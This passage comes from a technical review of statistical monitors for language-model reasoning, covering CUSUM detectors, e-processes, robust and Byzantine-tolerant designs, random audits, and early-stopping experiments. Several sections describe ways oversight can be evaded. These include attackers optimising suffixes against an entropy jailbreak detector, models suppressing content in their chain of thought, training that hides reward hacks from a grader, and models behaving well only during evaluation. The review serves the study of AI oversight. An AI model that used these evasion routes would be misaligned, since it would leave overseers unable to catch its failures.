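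Alshaalan and Rodrigues report no test against an attacker who knew about the entropy detector and optimised against it, though they acknowledge that someone could design suffixes to minimise the entropy shift. Some suffixes in the benchmark target LLaMA Guard instead. Their closest test of adaptation leaves one attack family out when setting the threshold. CUSUM's average F1 on the unseen families was then 0.45 to 0.49, slightly below the windowed detectors' 0.47 to 0.51. Much of the drop in F1 probably arises because harmless prompts outnumber a single family of attacks, which lowers F1 even if the error rates stay the same, but CUSUM also lost its advantage over the windowed detectors. The CUSUM statistic also rose more slowly on attacks designed to read fluently than on others. This slightly suggests that an attacker can weaken the signal, so the detector's power against a knowledgeable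 attacker could be much lower than in these results.

They claim no optimality for their detector, since entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio and successive tokens are strongly dependent.

### How far models control their written reasoning

A monitor that reads the chain of thought faces a different risk, that the model controls the text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, measured how well models can do this. It used over 13,000 tasks that combined a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The 13 models tested followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. Telling the models that their reasoning was being monitored raised this rate slightly, and longer reasoning lowered it. Further reinforcement learning cut the rate for one small mathematical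 model by more than a factor of ten.

By November OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Better base models and some changes in architecture also improve a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. The study concludes that models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable, but it calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies.

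Newer models do not always have more control, however. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed more control than any current model in October. The type of control also matters. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared twelve models and found that the ability to add text or change its style was mostly associated with better monitorability, while the ability to suppress content was sometimes associated with worse. A single score that combines these abilities can therefore rise without the monitor losing any evidence.

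Both of OpenAI's measures have risen in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those tests, says that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematical problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute's own report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

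Training pressure can remove evidence even if the model never reasons about a monitor. Cheng quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. The share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. A monitor that recognised only the hacks the model mentioned could have caught at most 89% of all hacks at the start of the first run and 64% at the end.

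Small amounts of such pressure may do less damage. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of some of its models during training and concluded that this probably had not affected monitorability much. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

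It may also be possible to reverse the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't show the model what to evade. They acknowledge, though, that no training objective can guarantee that the model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

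### Designing for the worst failure

If the designer doesn't know what failing traces will look like but can list the possibilities, robust statistics offers a monitor with the best possible worst-case performance. Peter Huber developed this idea for likelihood-ratio tests in 1965, assuming that each reading comes from the expected distribution with probability 1 − ε and from any other distribution with probability ε. He found the pair of healthy and failing distributions that is hardest to tell apart under this assumption, called the *least favourable distributions*. Their likelihood ratio is the ordinary ratio with a cap and a floor, which limit the effect of any single reading. Without a floor, if failure is expected to raise the average reading by one standard deviation, a reading six standard deviations below the healthy average subtracts 6.5 nats, which cancels the evidence from 13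 average failing tokens.

For the probe that fires on 5% of healthy steps and 20% of failing ones, an ε of 5% means that the rate could be as high as 9.75% on healthy traces and as low as 19% on failing ones. The divergence between the two rates falls from 0.140 to 0.039 nats, so a decision takes about 3.6 times as long. Nearly all of the added time comes from allowing for tampering with healthy traces. If the adversary can alter only failing traces, the rates are 5% and 19%, and the divergence is still 0.125 nats. A designer who doesn't expect users to provoke false alarms can therefore use Huber's protection with little added delay. However, the protection assumes that the adversary can replace only 5% of the readings.

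Jayakrishnan Unnikrishnan, Venugopal Veeravalli and Sean Meyn extended this approach to change detection in 2011. They proved that if the possible distributions can be ordered in a suitable way, a CUSUM designed for the least favourable pair has the shortest worst-case delay under Lorden's criterion. For a normal signal that shifts by at least some minimum amount, the least favourable shift is that minimum. Here are approximate delays in tokens for two such monitors, both with an ARL of 10,000, alongside a monitor designed for the true shift:

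| True shift | Designed for 1 | Designed for 0.25 | Designed for the true shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 26 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 58 | 49 |
| 0.25 | 524 | 153 | 153 |

The robust monitor catches an obvious failure 11 tokens later but a subtle one more than 370 tokens sooner, which seems a good trade for long traces. If the shift never falls below 0.25, an adversary who varies it from token to token can't raise the monitor's average delay above 153 tokens, because increasing a reading can never delay the alarm. If the adversary can push the shift down to 0.125, the sum stops drifting upwards and the delay rises to about 530 tokens. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the designer has good reason to assume a minimum shift of 0.25.

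### Using several signals when some are corrupt

A monitor that reads several signals may still work when the adversary controls some of them. Georgios Fellouris, Erhan Bayraktar and Lifeng Lai studied this problem in 2018 for sensor networks in which some sensors are *Byzantine*, meaning that an adversary can make them report anything. The designer has to assume that at most M sensors are corrupt, without knowing which ones.

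One suitable rule runs a separate CUSUM on each of K sensors, ignores the M highest sums and adds up the rest. Corrupt sensors can't trigger an alarm by reporting high values, since the rule discards that many. The worst they can do after an onset is to report nothing, in which case the rule discards M honest sums and counts the other K − 2M. If the honest sensors are independent and equally informative, the delay is therefore roughly

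ln(ARL) / [(K − 2M)D].

With five sensors, a D of 0.5 for each and an ARL of 10,000, this gives about 3.7 tokens when the designer trusts all of them, 6.1 when one may be corrupt and 18 when two may be. Tolerating two corrupt sensors removes the whole benefit of having more than one. With three corrupt sensors, the method fails.

The assumption that some signals stay uncorrupted is doubtful for language models. Token entropy, a probe and a verifier that reads the text all depend on the same model's computation, so one change in its behaviour may corrupt all three. Adding signals of the same kind increases K but may increase the number of corrupted signals just as fast.

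### Rewards that a strategic party cannot exploit

A designer can also try to make failing unprofitable for the adversary, instead of limiting what it can do to the signal. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) studies contracts in which a party pays an entry cost C, generates data step by step and receives a reward that depends on the evidence. Its main example is a drug company seeking approval from a regulator. The company knows more about its drug than the regulator does and can stop the trial whenever the results look good.

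They prove that when the reward comes at the end, a contract gives undeserving parties no expected profit if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost C is an e-process. The bets here are against the claim that the party is undeserving, which is the opposite direction from a trace monitor's bets. Suppose the contract pays 5C when the evidence first reaches 10 and another 50C when it first reaches 100. By Ville's inequality, an undeserving party reaches these levels with probabilities of at most 1/10 and 1/100. Each expected payment is therefore at most 0.5C, so together they at most cover the entry cost, whatever stopping rule the party uses.

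A developer who wants permission to run a model with less oversight is in a similar position to the drug company. The contract would protect against stopping the evaluation at a lucky moment, and the developer could choose the bets as the data arrive. But a deserving party also has to pay the entry cost and wait for enough evidence. A more serious problem is that the proof assumes an undeserving party's data come from one of the distributions the regulator has listed as undeserving. A model that behaves well only during the evaluation produces data from a different distribution, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

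### Random audits

Each of these defences still relies on a signal that differs between healthy and failing traces. An operator can avoid this by thoroughly checking a random share of traces, whatever the monitor reports. If the operator selects them after they are complete, and the model can't predict the selection, nothing in a trace can affect whether it is checked.

With an audit rate of 5%, the probability of selecting none of 50 independent failing traces is 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.077. Repeated failures make it more likely that an audit selects at least one, just as repeated attempts make it more likely that a user gets past a monitor. A 95% chance of selecting at least one failure requires 59 failing traces at a 5% audit rate and 299 at 1%.

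The check itself can also miss the fault. If it recognises only half of the failures it examines, the probability that all 50 go undetected rises from 7.7% to 28%. The probability of escaping selection depends on the number of failing traces, so 50 faults concentrated in five traces escape with a probability of 77%. A single failing trace escapes with a probability of 95%, so random audits are a poor defence against a failure that does its damage in a single trace.

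Audits can still deter an adversary that weighs gains against losses. With a 5% audit rate and a perfect check, the penalty for being caught has to be more than 19 times the gain from an undetected failure for cheating to be a loss on average. If the check misses half of the failures, the penalty has to be more than 39 times the gain. Deterrence may work on a user who could lose an account, but it's less clear what would count as a penalty for a model.

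Auditing unflagged traces also shows how many failures the monitor is missing. If 500 randomly chosen unflagged traces contain no failures and the check is reliable, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of unflagged traces are failing. This estimate holds even if an adversary has made failing traces look healthy to the monitor, unless those traces also look healthy to the auditor.

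## Experiments on ending reasoning early once the answer has settled

A monitor that stops a model to save computation is meant to detect the point after which more reasoning no longer improves the answer. Any rule can save more tokens by stopping sooner, so a comparison between two rules is fair only at similar token use or similar accuracy.

### The threshold rules of 2025

Later papers use a few simple rules as baselines. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) proposed one called DEER. Whenever the model writes a word such as "Wait", DEER prompts it for a trial answer and averages the highest token probability at each position of that answer. If this confidence exceeds a fixed threshold, the model stops and answers. Otherwise it resumes its reasoning. On four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, DEER shortened traces by 30% to 43% and raised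 average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Stopping early can raise accuracy because the model sometimes reaches the right answer and then abandons it. One of the four benchmarks was the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain there is three problems.

*EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) appends the marker that ends the reasoning and measures the entropy of the next token, without generating a whole trial answer. This takes about as much computation as generating one extra token. The model stops reasoning once a running estimate of the entropy's variance indicates that it has stabilized. On two mathematics benchmarks, this saved 12% to 22% of tokens without reducing accuracy. Dynasor is a well-known example of a third approach, answer convergence, which stops reasoning when successive trial answers agree.

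The thresholds in these rules are set by hand, and a threshold that suits one model may not suit another. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that DEER's confidence is too high on Qwen3 models. For this reason, DEER's developers had added a second condition, which requires the model to end its reasoning itself after the trial answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the second condition alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence threshold alone.

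### CUSUM on the entropy of trial answers

Xu and colleagues treat the moment the answer settles as a change point. They ask for a trial answer every 128 tokens and assume that its entropy follows one distribution, f₀, while the model is exploring and another, f₁, once the answer has settled. They estimate both distributions from histograms of the entropies before and after the transition in 100 traces on coding, mathematics, science and logic tasks. At each entropy reading, they add the logarithm of f₁/f₀ to Page's sum, and they stop the reasoning when the sum reaches a threshold h. Once the answer has settled, each reading adds 0.87 to 1.31 nats on average, depending on the model.

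With a signal that strong, the sum would reach an h of 9.2 in seven to eleven readings, and in theory that threshold is high enough to guarantee an average of 10,000 readings between false alarms. Xu and colleagues used thresholds of 35, 65 and 125 for their three models, chosen on 100 validation tasks to save as many tokens as possible without losing accuracy. Even 35 nominally guarantees an average of more than 10¹⁵ readings between false alarms, so the guarantee had no practical effect on the choice. Their reason for such high thresholds is that accuracy keeps improving for about 20 readings after the entropy drops. Dependence between readings is probably another reason.

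The high thresholds limit the savings. At 1.31 nats per reading, reaching a threshold of 125 takes about 95 readings, or 12,200 tokens. The same model's traces on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, averaged only 9,442 tokens, so many must have ended before the monitor could stop them. The monitor saved 4.9% of tokens on that set.

Here are the averages over three models and three benchmarks (the 2024 and 2025 AIME and GPQA-Diamond):

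| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens per trace | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 64.34% | 13,814 | – |
| CUSUM | 63.06% | 12,413 | 10.1% |
| DEER | 59.78% | 12,558 | 9.1% |
| Dynasor | 58.70% | 12,608 | 8.7% |

Xu and colleagues report that CUSUM saves 11.1% of tokens, but that figure is for one of the three models. Their token counts give an average saving of 10.1%. At nearly equal token use, CUSUM lost 1.3 points of accuracy, compared with 4.6 for DEER and 5.6 for Dynasor. One result inflates CUSUM's lead over Dynasor. With the DeepSeek model, Dynasor scored 19% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, which suggests a fault in how the experiment extracted its answers. If Dynasor had matched the model without early stopping on that test, its average accuracy would be about two points higher.

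The advantage of accumulating evidence is clearest in traces that waver. On the 2025 AIME with the DeepSeek model, 63% of traces returned to high entropy after first looking settled. On these traces, early stopping lowered accuracy by 14.6 points with DEER and 8.7 with Dynasor, but only 1.5 with CUSUM, because its sum falls again when the entropy rises. CUSUM used slightly more tokens than the other two. These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 62% without early stopping, but the main results give 41% for the same model and benchmark, so the breakdown may cover a different selection of traces.

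CUSUM detects that the model has settled on an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Among the DeepSeek model's traces that settled on a wrong answer, it cut the average length by 20%, from 19,210 tokens to 15,285. Among those that settled on a right answer, it cut the length by 13% but made about 4% of the answers wrong. Much of the saving comes from reaching wrong answers sooner, which saves money for an operator paying for tokens but doesn't help the user.

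The final CUSUM values can also serve as vote weights when a model attempts a problem many times. With 64 attempts at each problem in the 2025 AIME, weighted voting beat a plain majority vote by 3.33 points for one model, or one problem out of 30.

### Counting expressions of uncertainty

Some questions have no answer to settle on because they lack essential information, such as a number needed for the calculation. The model may speculate at length on such a question and then answer anyway. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) monitor for this by counting phrases in the reasoning text, so they need neither trial answers nor access to the model's internals. Here, a trace is healthy if the question is answerable and failing if essential information is missing.

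To find the phrases, they ran four models on 200 school mathematics problems, both in full and with everything but the final question removed. A classifier picked out word sequences that distinguished the two sets of traces, and they kept the 102 that express uncertainty, such as "cannot determine" and "missing information". They left out phrases built on "maybe" and "wait", which are common in ordinary reasoning. Adding those phrases back gave no consistent improvement.

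One of their two rules treats the phrases as a *renewal process*, meaning that the gaps between them are independent and share one distribution. If the gaps in healthy traces have a mean of μ tokens and a standard deviation of σ, the number of phrases Nₜ in the first t tokens is roughly normal for large t, with mean t/μ and variance tσ²/μ³. Every 250 tokens the monitor computes

Zₜ = (Nₜ − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

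and stops the trace if Zₜ is too high. To allow for k checks, it tests each one at the level 1 − (1 − alpha)^(1/k).

Suppose the gaps between phrases in healthy traces have a mean and standard deviation of 200 tokens. After 1,000 tokens, a healthy trace contains 5 phrases on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. An alpha of 5% over eight checks gives each check a level of 0.64%, which corresponds to a Zₜ of about 2.5. The monitor therefore stops the trace at 1,000 tokens if it has counted at least 11 phrases.

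Xie, Wang and colleagues present the rule as a practical approximation without an exact guarantee. The gaps are not really independent, and the normal distribution fits poorly when the expected count is one or two. Also, k comes from the median length of the calibration traces, so half of healthy traces may face more checks than the correction covers.

The other rule, Maxwise, makes no assumption about the gaps. At each check it calculates the density of phrases, which is the number of phrases divided by the number of tokens so far, and it records the highest density that each healthy calibration trace reaches. With 200 calibration traces and alpha at 5%, the threshold is the tenth-highest of these values. Schirmer and colleagues use the same conformal calibration, which also requires new healthy traces to resemble the calibration traces.

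The experiments deliberately broke that condition. Xie, Wang and colleagues calibrated on school mathematics and tested on four other sets of questions, with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate and then the power:

| Rule | School problems, one number removed | Simpler word problems | Competition problems | School and college multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
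| Trace length | 4.5% / 32% | 0.6% / 9% | 20.7% / 62% | 12.9% / 40% |
| DEER confidence | 5.1% / 37% | 2.1% / 19% | 16.7% / 62% | 20.2% / 53% |
| Renewal | 3.8% / 70% | 2.9% / 47% | 1.1% / 71% | 0.8% / 66% |
| Maxwise | 5.4% / 71% | 5.5% / 49% | 3.2% / 73% | 2.6% / 75% |

Power is low on the simpler problems because many of those traces end before the first check at 250 tokens. Across the four sets, the two phrase-counting rules saved 38% to 70% of the tokens spent on unanswerable questions.

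DEER's confidence was calibrated in the same way as the phrase density, yet its false-alarm rate rose to four times the target on the multiple-choice questions, so the difference must come from the signal. A linear probe did even worse. It separated the two kinds of trace almost perfectly on held-out school problems (AUROC 0.9995 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model), but it wrongly stopped about 40% of healthy traces on the competition and multiple-choice questions. The wording models use when information is missing seems to be similar across kinds of mathematics, while confidence and activations also reflect how hard or unfamiliar the problem is.

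Counting phrases can detect only what the model writes down. To estimate how much the text reveals, Xie, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the test questions. The two rules achieved 82% to 85% of the classifier's power on mathematics.

### Conformal Thinking: one threshold to answer, another to give up

A model can also waste reasoning on problems that are too hard for it, because its confidence may never reach the level needed to stop. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two thresholds. The model answers when its confidence in its trial answer reaches the upper threshold, and gives up when its confidence is below the lower one.

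A constant lower threshold would act only if confidence fell, and on a hopeless problem it may simply stay low. The lower threshold therefore rises with the number of tokens used, w:

lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(w − sB))),

where B is the token budget, l and u are the lowest and highest values, c sets the steepness and s the position of the midpoint. With l = 0, u = 0.9 and s = 0.5, a model that has used half of its budget must be at least 45% confident to continue.

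The two mistakes have separate limits. For the upper threshold, the loss is 1 if the model stops with a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. For the lower threshold, the loss is the share of the remaining steps, including the current one, at which the trial answer would have been right. This second loss can be small even when the user loses a correct answer. If a model gives up with 20 steps left and would have found the right answer only at the last of them, the loss is 0.05. The average loss can therefore stay below 5% even if the model gives up on more than 5% of solvable problems.

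To set a threshold, the method takes the average loss on n labelled traces and adds an allowance for bad luck,

√(ln(1/delta) / (2n)),

where delta is the accepted chance of exceeding the target. It then chooses the most efficient threshold whose total stays within the target. The experiments used 50 traces for calibration. For a delta of 5%, the allowance is then 0.173, so no target below about 17% is attainable, even if the 50 traces contain no errors at all. A 5% target would take 600 error-free traces. The exact binomial bound described earlier would need only 59 for the upper threshold, so much of this cost comes from the choice of formula.

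Wang, Suresh and colleagues repeated the calibration on 40 random splits of about 1,000 AIME problems, using Qwen3-8B. With the allowance, error rates on the remaining problems stayed below the target. Without it, they often exceeded the target, especially for the lower threshold, which has more parameters to overfit. When the thresholds were calibrated on short traces and tested on long ones, the upper threshold still met its target, but the lower one did not, because its shape depends on how long the reasoning takes. Moving between AIME and GPQA-Diamond did not push error rates above the target, though the allowance may have been large enough to offset the effect of the change.

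The lower threshold saves more when the model can't solve a larger share of the problems. It added little when solvable problems outnumbered unsolvable ones by three to one. When at least half the problems were unsolvable, it produced clear savings at similar accuracy, because most unsolvable problems otherwise ran to the token limit.

Abandoning traces at the lower threshold can also raise the error rate among answers accepted at the upper one. Suppose 100 answers would be accepted with the upper threshold alone, and 10 of them are wrong. If 18 of the traces that would have been right are abandoned at the lower threshold, and none of the others are, 10 of the remaining 82 answers are wrong, and the error rate rises from 10% to 12%. The number of wrong answers has not increased, so a limit on wrong early answers as a share of all traces still holds, but a limit on the error rate among accepted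 answers may not.

### Two e-processes, one to commit and one to abstain

Lee and colleagues try to avoid calibration. Their *commit* process is the e-process described earlier, which gains wealth while the current run of identical trial answers is longer than its recent average. Their *abstain* process bets that the signal will fall. Its wealth is multiplied at each step by 1 + λₜ if the signal has dropped, by 1 − λₜ if it has risen, and by 1 if it is unchanged. For both processes, the betting fraction λₜ is the sum of past gains divided by one plus the sum of their squares, kept between 0 and 0.5, so the bets grow after a run of successes. The model answers if the commit process reaches 1/alpha first and abstains if the abstain process does. If neither reaches 1/alpha, the model reasons to the end.

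They tested three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on four mathematics benchmarks. For comparison, they ran Conformal Thinking with 50 calibration traces and three choices of signal. The table shows the best accuracy each method reached within a given share of full token use, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Without early stopping, accuracy was 0.726.

| Token use | E-processes, both exits | Best calibrated rule, both exits | E-process, commit only | Best calibrated rule, upper threshold only |
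|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.441 | 0.352 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| 50% | 0.574 | 0.441 | 0.567 | 0.545 |
| 70% | 0.656 | 0.486 | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| 90% | 0.690 | 0.645 | 0.690 | 0.683 |

At half the tokens, the e-processes lead the calibrated rule by 13 points with both exits active and by two with only the exit for confident answers. Most of the difference arises because switching on the calibrated rule's lower threshold cuts its best accuracy at that budget from 0.545 to 0.441. When it monitors the entropy of the first answer token, the rule with both thresholds never exceeds 0.445 at any token budget, so it must be abandoning many problems that the model would have solved. The small calibration set and the lenient loss may both contribute. An operator who noticed this would switch off the lower threshold, which would shrink the e-processes' lead to 0.574 against 0.545.

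The choice of signal matters more than the choice of test. At half the tokens and with both exits, the e-processes reach 0.574 with answer stability, 0.444 with the entropy of the first answer token and 0.364 with token confidence. The last two signals tend to rise early and then stay near their maximum, so a bet that the signal will exceed its own recent average wins almost nothing, even though the model is confident. A fixed threshold works better on such plateaus. With the commit process alone, stopping on token confidence never saved even 30% of the tokens. In the fairest comparison of the two tests, both use the stability signal and only the exit for confident answers, and the e-process leads 0.567 to 0.538.

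Alpha does not limit wrong answers. At an alpha of 10%, 26% of all traces stopped early on a wrong answer when the full trace would have ended on a right one. At 1%, the share was still 13%. The assumption of no drift fails badly, as expected when most traces settle. The commit process's final wealth would average at most one if the assumption held, but it averaged between 158 and 1,118 over the 12 combinations. Lee and colleagues derive a weaker bound for this case, alpha multiplied by the average wealth, but it is uninformative because it exceeds one in every combination, even at an alpha of 1%.

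An operator can still use the same alpha across models and benchmarks without calibration data, whereas thresholds that Lee and colleagues calibrated for one model and benchmark performed much worse on others. But the error rate varies even when alpha is fixed. With alpha set to 10%, the share of traces stopped on a wrong answer that would have become right ranged from 16% to 41%.

### What the trial answers cost

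Lee and colleagues request a trial answer at every blank line. If the monitor never stops the trace, these requests add 45% to 85% to the number of tokens. If the extra tokens build up evenly, the monitor saves tokens only if it stops the trace before a point between 54% and 69% of its full length, depending on the size of the overhead.

The e-processes have a smaller advantage in the paper's analysis of total computation, which includes trial answers. At half the computation of a full trace, they reach an accuracy of 0.478, compared with 0.434 for the best calibrated rule and 0.435 for cutting every trace off at the same point. The paper reports that measuring in tokens instead, with trial answers still included, changes these accuracies by only 0.01 to 0.02. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.574 in its main results, which are also meant to include trial answers, so the main results probably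 leave out at least part of that computation.

Less frequent trial answers take much less computation. Xu and colleagues request one every 128 tokens. On the 2025 AIME, their method cut running time by 17%, from 504 to 419 seconds per problem, while the number of tokens fell by 19%. Requesting an answer every 64 tokens did not improve accuracy, and requesting one every 256 tokens lowered it by 0.8 points.

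### Other subjects and larger models

All four sequential methods have some results outside mathematics, but most are weaker. Xu and colleagues kept the same threshold for questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, where CUSUM saved 12% of tokens and lost 0.85 points of accuracy. On predicting the output of computer programs, it saved 10% but lost 4.3 points, no better than DEER. The phrase-counting rules kept false alarms at 1–6% on science questions, but their power fell to 25–32%. Some of the supposedly unanswerable questions could be answered from the options alone, but this explains little of the drop, since Maxwise's power was only 36% on 43 questions that another model had confirmed as unanswerable.

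The e-processes transferred better. With 40% of the tokens, they reached 0.528 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 0.465 for the best calibrated rule and 0.447 for simply cutting traces off. On a test of predicting program outputs, the corresponding figures were 0.447, 0.348 and 0.368. Both tasks have a short answer that the monitor can extract and compare from one step to the next, unlike an essay or a long program.

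Lee and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the largest in the experiments on sequential methods, and the e-processes still performed best at every reported budget. The earlier EAT rule is the only one of these methods that its developers tested on a commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could not read that model's token probabilities, so they fed its reasoning to a local 4-billion-parameter model and used the local model's entropy to decide when to stop.

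Every model that these studies stopped early dates from 2025, and stopping early may save less on newer ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, CUSUM saved 15.5% of tokens on the oldest of the three models but 5.6% and 11.1% on the two Qwen3 models. The gap was wider on hard problems, where CUSUM saved 20% on the oldest model and much less on the other two, whose long traces on those problems seem to have contained less redundant reasoning.

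## Experiments on flagging traces that will end in failure

A monitor that waits for the answer to settle treats right and wrong answers alike. Other monitors try to predict whether the outcome will be wrong or harmful. They learn from past traces labeled only with the final outcome, so a failed trace counts as failing from its first step, even if the model makes its only mistake near the end.

### E-valuator on six datasets

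E-valuator estimates a likelihood ratio from a verifier's scores and sets its threshold on calibration traces that ended in success. Sadhuka and colleagues tested it on six datasets with three agents. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned step by step through competition mathematics (MATH and AIME) and difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), while a process reward model scored each step. Two tool-using agents, Aviary and OctoTools, answered school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each tool call, Claude Haiku 3.5 gave a probability that the agent would succeed. The verifiers were all fairly weak, with average AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70.

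The experiments compared e-valuator with four simpler rules. The "raw" rule flags a trace when the verifier's estimate of success drops below alpha, and the "recalibrated" rule does the same after adjusting the estimates to match observed success rates. The "single threshold" rule applies e-valuator's calibration step directly to the verifier's score. The "uncalibrated ratio" rule compares the estimated likelihood ratio with 1/alpha, except at the last step, where it uses a randomly lowered threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues calibrated on 20% of the traces, tested on the rest and repeated this for 50 random splits.

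E-valuator and the single threshold kept false alarms within the target on every dataset, while the uncalibrated ratio exceeded it on four of the six. Here are the results on HotpotQA with a target of 40%:

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 60% | 84% |
| Uncalibrated ratio | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Single threshold | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator has more than twice the power of the single threshold, but it also flags more than twice as many healthy traces. The single threshold's false-alarm rate probably fell so far below its target because Haiku's written probabilities take only a few distinct values, so moving the threshold past one of them changes the rate a lot. The raw rule uses a different threshold on the same score, so an operator could reach a false-alarm rate of 31% by choosing between the two thresholds at random for each trace. This would give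 a power of 55%, well below E-valuator's 78%, so combining the scores from several steps seems to help here.

The token savings are less impressive. On MATH, aborting flagged traces used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the original accuracy, which fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept 84% of the accuracy with the same share of tokens. The three rules that use only the verifier's current score did worse than random skipping, as they used more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. Sadhuka and colleagues also report a more useful saving on a dataset they do not name, where they kept up to 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

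A few hundred labelled traces were enough for stable results. With only 100 traces from MATH, half go to training the classifiers, and the other half contains about 28 healthy traces. With the settings Sadhuka and colleagues used, a 10% target needs at least 49 healthy traces, so the monitor would never raise an alarm.

### A single calibrated threshold catches up

In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues again compared e-valuator with a single calibrated threshold, using other models and verifiers. On MATH, they monitored Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored every step. They tested two versions of the single threshold, one set to meet the false-alarm target on average and the other to meet it with high probability. They ran e-valuator with its calibrated threshold and with the uncalibrated threshold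 of 1/alpha.

The calibrated e-valuator and the high-probability threshold had about the same power. The threshold that met its target only on average had slightly more power than the high-probability one, as expected from its weaker guarantee. The uncalibrated e-process had the most power at strict targets, partly because it exceeded the 5% and 10% false-alarm targets on Mistral's traces.

Schirmer and colleagues also tested two sets of harmful conversations. FineHarm contains single replies. A small model trained to spot harmful content token by token scored each reply as it grew. The single thresholds had the most power on this set, close to 100%. Anthropic's Red Teaming data contains long conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The general safety classifier Llama Guard scored each conversation after every turn. E-valuator had the most power on this set, but no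 method reached 80%. They attribute the gap between the datasets to the verifiers, because only FineHarm's verifier was trained for this task. The conversations also differ, so the verifiers may not explain the whole gap.

The same false-alarm rate affects Haiku 4.5 and Mistral very differently. Suppose a monitor catches every failure and also flags 10% of healthy traces. Over 1,000 math problems, it would raise 100 correct alarms and 90 false ones on Haiku 4.5, compared with 740 correct and 26 false on Mistral. Nearly half the alarms on Haiku 4.5, the stronger model, would be wrong. Results from weak models can therefore make aborting flagged traces look much more attractive than it would be in practice.

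When Schirmer and colleagues instead set the threshold to limit missed detections, Haiku 4.5's healthy traces triggered more false alarms than Mistral's. One reason may be that Haiku produced few failing traces for calibration, which forces a more cautious threshold. Its mistakes may also look more plausible to the verifier. Sadhuka and colleagues note that E-valuator could also limit missed detections by swapping the roles of healthy and failing traces.

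### Which method raises its alarms sooner

The two studies differ on whether e-valuator flags failing traces sooner than other methods. On MATH with a 30% target, Sadhuka and colleagues found that e-valuator took 5.5 steps on average to flag a failing trace, while every alternative took at least 6.8. Schirmer and colleagues found that single thresholds flagged failing traces about halfway through and that e-valuator took much longer.

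Schirmer and colleagues measure delay as a fraction of the trace's length and average it only over the failures a monitor catches. A monitor that also catches harder cases can therefore look slower. Suppose there are 100 failing traces of 20 steps each. Monitor A flags 60 of them at step 8 and misses the rest. Monitor B flags the same 60 at step 8 and another 30 at step 18. The average delay is 40% of the trace for A and about 57% for B, because B's average includes the 30 later catches.

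| Monitor | Failures caught | Average delay, caught failures only | Average delay, misses counted as full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40% | 64% |
| B | 90 | 57% | 61% |

Monitor B is never slower than A on any trace, yet its average delay on caught failures is 17 points longer.

This bias may explain part of e-valuator's delay on MATH, where Schirmer and colleagues say it caught more failures. It probably can't explain a large gap between monitors with similar power. If a monitor catches half of the failures with an average delay of 50%, catching another 5% of the failures at the very last step raises the average only to about 55%. On FineHarm, the bias favours e-valuator because the single thresholds caught more failures, but the thresholds still raised their alarms earlier.

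The comparison in which e-valuator was faster has two problems. First, Sadhuka and colleagues do not state how they count failures that never trigger an alarm. If they count them at full length, a method that catches more failures automatically gets a shorter average. Second, the methods had different actual false-alarm rates, and almost any monitor can raise alarms sooner if it may flag more healthy traces. On HotpotQA with a 40% target, e-valuator averaged 3.2 steps and the single threshold 4.3, but e-valuator flagged 31% of healthy traces and the single threshold only 12%.

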